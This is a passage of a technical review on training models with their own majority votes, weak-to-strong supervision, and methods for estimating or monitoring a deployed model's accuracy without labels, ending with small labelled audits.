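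The damage was greatest for weaker models. On a 500-problem test from MATH, Llama-3.2-3B got worse on 53.8% of problems, compared with 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. The Llama figure probably exaggerates the harm, because that model's overall accuracy on the same test rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. It avoided getting worse on only 46.2% of the problems, so it must still have solved some of the others.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

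Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain why training on votes works as well as it does. Each update adds up the changes that many questions would make to the same weights. The sum of the changes from 25 wrong labels is only about five times as large as a single change if their directions are unrelated, but 25 times as large if they all point the same way. Correct labels share a direction to some extent, so in a large batch they outweigh errors in unrelated directions.

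Wilson and colleagues tested this on batches of 256 questions with 16 solutions each. They calculated two updates from the same solutions, one using the votes and one using the true answers. After they corrected for sampling noise, the two updates pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error, for all five models. At practical batch sizes, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question.

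They then flipped some of the true rewards. Flipping 20% or 30% at random did not change the average direction of the update. When they instead flipped 20% by a shared rule, marking the longest correct solutions wrong and the shortest wrong solutions right, the update's agreement with the true direction fell to 0.29, where 1 means identical. With 31% flipped by the same rule, agreement was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the true direction.

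This account fits the way answers lock in. When He and colleagues trained on one question at a time with a confidence reward, the model's most likely answer changed between right and wrong in only 3 of 25 cases. In that set-up a question's own label controls the whole update, whereas in a large batch the other questions can correct it. After 20 updates of vote training, Wilson and colleagues' model got a correct majority on 13 of 66 hard problems where its majority had been wrong, though none of the 66 had been deliberately included in the training set. Random variation between samples would have produced about a third as many corrections.

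Training on votes and training on true answers began with equal updates but produced different models. After those 20 updates, vote training had raised the accuracy of single answers on the 500-problem test by 23.7 points, and true answers had raised it by 26.2. The accuracy of the majority of 64 answers rose by 2.6 and 9.9 points, respectively. The errors also accumulated across updates slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Wilson and colleagues stopped before any full collapse and trained only one Qwen model. Qwen models sometimes improve even when the rewards are unrelated to correctness, so some of the gain may not come from the votes.

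Answering 1 to every question is the extreme case of a shared error, because every question pushes the weights in the same direction. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) studies this coupling between questions, and 71% of its 924 training runs collapsed. A theory based on the network's initial coupling could rank conditions by their risk of collapse, but it predicted the usual outcome in only 71% of conditions, compared with 73% for always predicting collapse.

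The studies agree that voting can produce large early gains, which depend on what the model knew beforehand, and that the vote reward stops tracking correctness if training goes on long enough with many questions. They disagree on whether a wrong vote does much harm to the model's accuracy on that question, probably in part because of differences in batch size. Most of the studies used small models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, and mathematics was by far the most common subject.

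### Votes that a computer can check

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) added evidence from outside the model. A separate language model turns each solution into a short Python program, a computer runs it, and solutions whose answers match the program's output count for more in the vote. In the earlier example, suppose the outputs match eight of the ten solutions that end in 12 and two of the 14 that end in 15. If each matching solution gets five votes and every other solution gets one, 12 wins by 42 votes to 22.

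The table shows the average accuracy on three maths tests, after each model had trained on the test questions without their answers.

| Model | Before training | Plain vote | Vote weighted by code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 23.0% | 45.9% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.8% | 31.8% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.0% | 65.5% | 67.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.1% | 21.5% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.1% | 35.4% | 38.2% |

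The checks added 1.5 to 2.9 points, much less than the vote did. Some of the vote's very large gains, such as the rise from 2.8%, may come from the model learning to present its answers in the expected format. The checks helped most on the hardest test, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. They can fail when the model that writes the program misreads the problem in the same way as the model that solved it.

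In a related study by He and colleagues, a model judged its own solutions to puzzles where the goal is to write an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. Judging a solution is easier than finding one. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200, then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the share of correct solutions kept rising.

### Labels from a weaker model

Another way to break the loop is to use labels from a model that does not change. Shafayat and colleagues had the original Qwen model label all the questions in advance. Training stayed stable and reached about the same accuracy as training on the updated model's votes. Wilson and colleagues found that such labels were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but moved the model much less in the right direction.

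In weak-to-strong training, the fixed labeller is a smaller, less capable model than the student. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) to imitate a future in which people must supervise systems more capable than themselves.

1. Train a small model on true labels.
2. Let it label new examples.
3. Train a large pretrained model on those labels.
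4. Train another copy of the large model on the true labels, as a ceiling.

They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

recovered share = (student − labeller) / (ceiling − labeller)

If the labeller is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the recovered share is 0.5, because the student gains 15 of the 30 points between the labeller and the ceiling. A student that only matches its labeller scores 0. The formula resembles the benefit ratio for groups, but it measures gains from the labeller's accuracy.

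On language-understanding tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. On chess puzzles, the share recovered fell towards zero when the labeller was much weaker than the student. For predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, the share was only about 10%.

Burns and colleagues improved the results on language tasks by adding the student's own pseudo-labels to the loss:

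L = (1 − α) · CE(labeller's label, p) + α · CE(student's own hard label, p)

Here p is the student's prediction, CE is the cross-entropy and α sets how much weight the student's own predictions get relative to the labeller's. Training with this loss raised the typical recovered share from about 25% to nearly 80% when the gap between labeller and student was widest. It worked better on some kinds of task than on others. The results may also be too optimistic, because the student's pretraining included human writing about similar tasks, and such writing may not exist for the tasks that future systems will face.

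A student can outperform its labeller because it has already learned a good deal about the task. The theorem on students that correct their teachers covers the case where correctly labelled neighbours outnumber the mistakes. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses another case, linear models that learn by adjusting a limited set of features. The student inherits the labeller's random errors in the features they share, but in features only the labeller uses, the variance of those errors is multiplied by the student's number of features divided by the number of pseudo-labels. With 100 features and 10,000 pseudo-labels, 1% of that variance remains.

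Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* that a student doesn't need to be an advanced language model to outperform its labeller. In their analysis, a network with many more units than its labeller can do so if training stops before the student fits the labeller's mistakes. They also proved that the gain is limited.

Tests on language models support the idea that a student model should differ from its labeller. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that students gained more when they and their labellers had learned different things. They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so these gains could shrink as models improve.

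A student model can also tolerate more wrong labels in subjects it already knows well. Rahman and colleagues took 2,048 questions with true answers and replaced some of the answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on maths and science when up to 70% of the answers were wrong. Llama models did noticeably worse once half were wrong, and so did Qwen on graph puzzles, which its pretraining had barely covered. The outcome therefore depends on more than the labeller's error rate. In tests by Wilson and colleagues, making 20% of the rewards wrong did no lasting harm when the errors were random, but ruined the update when they followed a rule. A weak labeller with a consistent misconception makes errors that follow a rule.

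## Can failure be noticed without labels?

Researchers could detect the collapses described so far because they had the true labels, which they hid from the model. The operator of a deployed model has only the inputs and the model's predictions. Several methods estimate accuracy or raise an alarm from these alone, but each relies on an assumption that unlabelled data cannot fully confirm.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

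The earlier filter gives each message one score. Wanted mail clusters around −2, spam clusters around +2, and a threshold of 0 classifies 97.7% of messages correctly. In a second world with the same distribution of scores but the classes swapped, the same filter gets 2.3% right. The inputs, predictions and confidences are identical in both worlds, so any accuracy estimate based on them alone is also identical. An estimate of 97.7% is wrong by about 95 points in the second world. The safest guess, 50%, is off by about 48 points in both. Collecting more unlabelled messages does not help. As *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out, they describe the inputs more precisely but cannot be used to tell which labelling produced them.

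Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even given everything about the old data and the exact distribution of the new inputs, a method can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if its assumptions also determine P(y|x), the right answer for each new input. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best classifier. To see why, compare two spam filters that differ only in how they label messages mentioning a "crypto wallet". Anyone who knew the accuracy of both could tell whether most of those messages were spam. Repeating the comparison for every kind of message would recover all the right answers.

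Either of two common assumptions is enough to estimate a classifier's accuracy without new labels. Under covariate shift, the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. Under label shift, only the class proportions change. The operator has to know which assumption applies, because the same data can give different estimates. Suppose half of the old messages were spam, and the word "prize" appeared in 90% of spam and 30% of wanted mail. A filter that calls every "prize" message spam was right 80% of the time. This month 42% of messages contain the word, down from 60%. The filter's estimated accuracy is now about 82% under covariate shift and 74% under label shift.

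- If this is label shift, spam has fallen to 20% of messages, and the filter's accuracy is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 70% = 74%.
- If it is covariate shift, a "prize" message is still spam 75% of the time and any other message is still wanted 87.5% of the time, so the accuracy is 0.42 × 75% + 0.58 × 87.5% = 82%.

According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), methods that estimate performance without labels commonly assume that the right answer for a given input has not changed. Most research on continual adaptation makes the same assumption, and Maharana and colleagues limit their survey to such work. This excludes concept shift, where the right answer does change. In their example, road features that indicate a safe surface in dry weather can indicate an unsafe one in the wet.

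### Confidence above a threshold

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence, which is too high for an overconfident model. Garg and colleagues proposed a correction called average thresholded confidence (ATC).

1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled data from the old distribution that it has not trained on.
2. Find the confidence threshold that the same share of those predictions exceeds.
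3. On the new data, report the share of predictions above that threshold.

Suppose the model got 900 of 1,000 old examples right, and 900 of those 1,000 predictions had a confidence above 0.72. If 760 of 1,000 new predictions exceed 0.72, the estimated accuracy is 76%. The confidences need not be calibrated, but the share of predictions above the threshold has to match the model's accuracy on the new data as well as on the old.

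The assumption held well for moderate shifts but poorly when the new data contained unfamiliar kinds of object. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in points, for one network design after temperature scaling. "Agreement" is the method described in the next section. The last four rows come from tests with broad object classes, each made up of several narrower kinds.

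| New data | Average confidence | Agreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classes, newly collected photographs | 6.9 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, damaged photographs | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Living things, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new kinds | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Other objects, familiar kinds | 16.1 | 16.6 | 10.3 |
| Other objects, new kinds | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

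Garg and colleagues tested only classifiers that did not change after training. Self-training raises confidence, so more predictions can pass a threshold set beforehand even as accuracy falls. For the same reason, average confidence differed from accuracy by 58 percentage points when Tent adapted a network to a changing stream of damaged CIFAR-100 photographs.

### Agreement between models

Another approach is to train the same network twice on the same data, with different random starting weights or a different order of examples, and count how often the two copies disagree on unlabelled inputs. If each copy has an error of 10%, they could disagree on 0% to 20% of inputs. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that the disagreement rate was close to the error rate. On several image datasets, the error was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement.

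They proved that the disagreement rate and the error rate are equal on average if the whole collection of possible training runs is calibrated. Suppose 80% of runs would call a message spam and 20% would call it wanted. Two random runs disagree on it with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. If the collection is calibrated, 80% of such messages really are spam, and a random run is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 32%.

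In the world with swapped classes, every run makes the same mistakes, so the runs agree and the estimated error is close to zero. Less extreme failures occur in practice. Jiang and colleagues tested pretrained networks on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and the equality roughly held for most pairs of training and test styles. It failed for networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and for networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

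Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular, because checking calibration on new data needs the labels the method was meant to avoid. In a test with 25 networks, they also found that calibration worsened as disagreement rose and was worse still under distribution shift. The theory therefore gives the least assurance in the conditions where an operator most needs it, although the measured gap between error and disagreement stopped growing at high disagreement.

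Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use agreement among many networks and don't assume calibration. For each pair of networks, they measure how often the two agree on the old data and on the new. After a standard rescaling, the points often lie close to a straight line, and the line relating accuracy on the old data to accuracy on the new is then nearly the same. On CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial fog, the agreement line predicts 88.3% accuracy for a network with 95% accuracy on clean images. The line fitted to true accuracies gives 87.4%.

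On eight datasets where the pattern held, the average error was between 0.3 and 3.9 percentage points. It was about 5 percentage points on tissue scans and wildlife-camera photographs, where the plotted points did not form a line. The operator can check for a line using only unlabelled data, a warning sign that the other estimators lack. The two lines have been seen to coincide for neural networks, but there is no proof that they must. The pattern did not hold for random forests and other older models, so the method may not suit malware detectors built from decision trees.

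### Agreement under random changes

Training many networks is impractical when the model changes with every batch. AETTA, by Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2024), approximates this with a single network. For each batch, it runs the network once normally and ten times with random parts switched off, and counts how often the answers differ. It assumes that the altered runs behave like separately trained networks and are calibrated as a group.

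A collapsing model is no longer calibrated. It grows more confident as its accuracy falls, so the runs agree on wrong answers. AETTA therefore multiplies the disagreement by a factor that grows as the predictions crowd into fewer classes:

estimated error = (E / Eₘₐₓ)⁻³ × disagreement

E is the entropy of the average prediction over the batch, and Eₘₐₓ is its highest possible value. Suppose there are 100 classes and the model spreads its predictions evenly over ten of them. E is then half of Eₘₐₓ and the factor is 8, so a disagreement of 5% becomes an estimated error of 40%.

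Lee and colleagues tested AETTA with six adaptation methods on changing streams of damaged photographs. Its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 6.0 points on CIFAR-10, 5.7 on CIFAR-100 and 9.2 on ImageNet. Using average confidence as the estimate gave errors of 15.3, 40.7 and 19.7 points. AETTA did much worse with some methods, and was off by an average of 19 points with one of them on ImageNet.

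The correction also raises the estimated error whenever predictions crowd into a few classes, whether or not the model has failed. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* points out that predictions may crowd because the model has collapsed or because the data contain only those classes, and that unlabelled data cannot show which. In the earlier stream with 50 of 1,000 classes, a model that correctly predicted only those 50 would get a factor of about 5.5, which would turn a disagreement of 10% into an estimated error of 55%.

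Lee and colleagues used the estimates to decide when to reset a model, which raised average accuracy over the six methods by 11.7 points. Resetting at every true change in the type of damage raised it by 8.7 points. Nearly all the gain came from Tent and EATA, which had been collapsing. Three previously stable methods each lost 5 to 6 points because of unnecessary resets.

### An alarm with a guarantee

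An accuracy estimate fluctuates by chance, so an operator who checks it thousands of times will eventually see a bad value from a healthy model. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, designed an alarm that limits the risk of such false alarms. It tracks the model's running error, the average error over all batches since deployment, where each batch's error is that of the model version in use at the time. The alarm goes off when a cautious lower bound on the running error exceeds a cautious upper bound on the source model's error by more than a tolerance, usually 5 points.

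The method uses the model's uncertainty (one minus its confidence) in place of the missing labels. Using 1,000 labelled examples from the old data, it sets the cut-off that best separates right predictions from wrong ones, and it adjusts the cut-off whenever the model changes. Suppose 30% of new predictions are above the cut-off, and 4% of the old predictions were correct but above it. The running error is then at least about 26%, before allowing for chance.

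The guarantee limits false alarms. In the tests, the probability of ever raising an alarm while the running error stayed within the tolerance was at most 20%, however long the stream lasted. The guarantee does not ensure that every failure is caught, or caught quickly. Suppose a model's error is 10% for 1,000 batches and then jumps to 50%. The running error takes another 143 batches to pass 15%, and the cautious bounds add to the delay.

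The guarantee holds only if the share of unsure but correct predictions does not exceed its level on the old data plus the share of confident but wrong ones. Fog, for example, might break this condition by making the model unsure about many inputs that it still classifies correctly. Checking the condition requires labels. Confident mistakes don't break the guarantee, but they hide the failure. If the classes swapped places, the condition would hold and the alarm would not go off.

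The guarantee also assumes that the inputs are independent, which the frames of a video are not. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) describes a related monitor for forecasting models that lost its false-alarm guarantee because its successive scores were not independent: each covered 96 future values and shared 95 of them with the next.

On ImageNet photographs with the most severe noise, the alarm went off within 25 steps for all four adaptation methods that Schirmer and colleagues tried. It stayed silent on undamaged photographs and on satellite images whose error rose but remained within the tolerance. It also detected a collapse that the researchers deliberately caused by giving Tent a very high learning rate. The alarm failed under severe shift when the adaptation method changed only the network's last layer, because uncertainty then varied too little between inputs. Measuring each input's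 distance from the nearest class centre worked better for those methods.

### A small labelled audit

A few true labels remove most of these difficulties. Suppose a person checks 200 randomly chosen predictions and finds 180 correct. The estimated accuracy is 90%, and its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) = 0.042,

or about 4 points either way. The margin hardly depends on whether the model made ten thousand predictions or ten million. It shrinks slowly, so halving it takes 800 labels. If the classes had swapped places, the first ten labels would almost certainly show it.

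If the filter handles 10,000 messages a day and a person can label one in 30 seconds, the audit takes an hour and 40 minutes, while labelling the whole day's mail takes about 83 hours.

An operator could raise an alarm whenever fewer than 172 of the 200 predictions are right. This would happen in about 3% of audits if the model's accuracy were still 90% and in about 98% if it had fallen to 80%, but in only about 30% if it had fallen to 87%. Over a year of weekly audits, even a model that stayed at 90% would have more than a three in four chance of at least one false alarm, so regular audits also need bounds like those of Schirmer and colleagues. Rare classes need separate attention. If 5% of messages are spam, a random sample of 200 contains only about ten spam messages, far too few to measure how much spam the filter catches.

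Unlabelled data can make an error estimate based on a few human labels more precise. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses another model to label a large sample and a few human labels to correct that model's bias. Suppose the other model marks 14% of a large sample of predictions as wrong. On 200 predictions that people also check, it marks 12% as wrong and people mark 10%. The corrected error rate is 14% + (10% − 12%) = 12%. This estimate is right on average no matter how poor the other model is, but a poor model makes it less precise.

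They tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs with gradually increasing noise, using one labelled and 15 unlabelled images per step. The true running error passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the true labels raised one at about step 800. Schirmer and colleagues' label-free monitor raised none during the test, but its cut-offs were designed for models that adapt, and the monitored network did not. The other model's labels brought the alarm forward by only about 40 steps, so most of the advantage over the label-free monitor came from the single true label at each step.

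Repairing a model usually takes more labels than detecting its failure. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an example in which a fixed share of the new labels is randomly wrong. An audit has to estimate only one number, the model's new accuracy, while a classifier retrained from scratch on the same few labels may fit the random errors.

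Still, repairing a detector need not take many labels. In the malware experiments, 50 a month greatly improved the detector when people labelled the programs it was least sure about. Those labels could not also be used to estimate its overall accuracy, because a detector makes far more mistakes on such programs than on the rest. Fifty randomly chosen labels would give an unbiased estimate, but they improved the detector much less.
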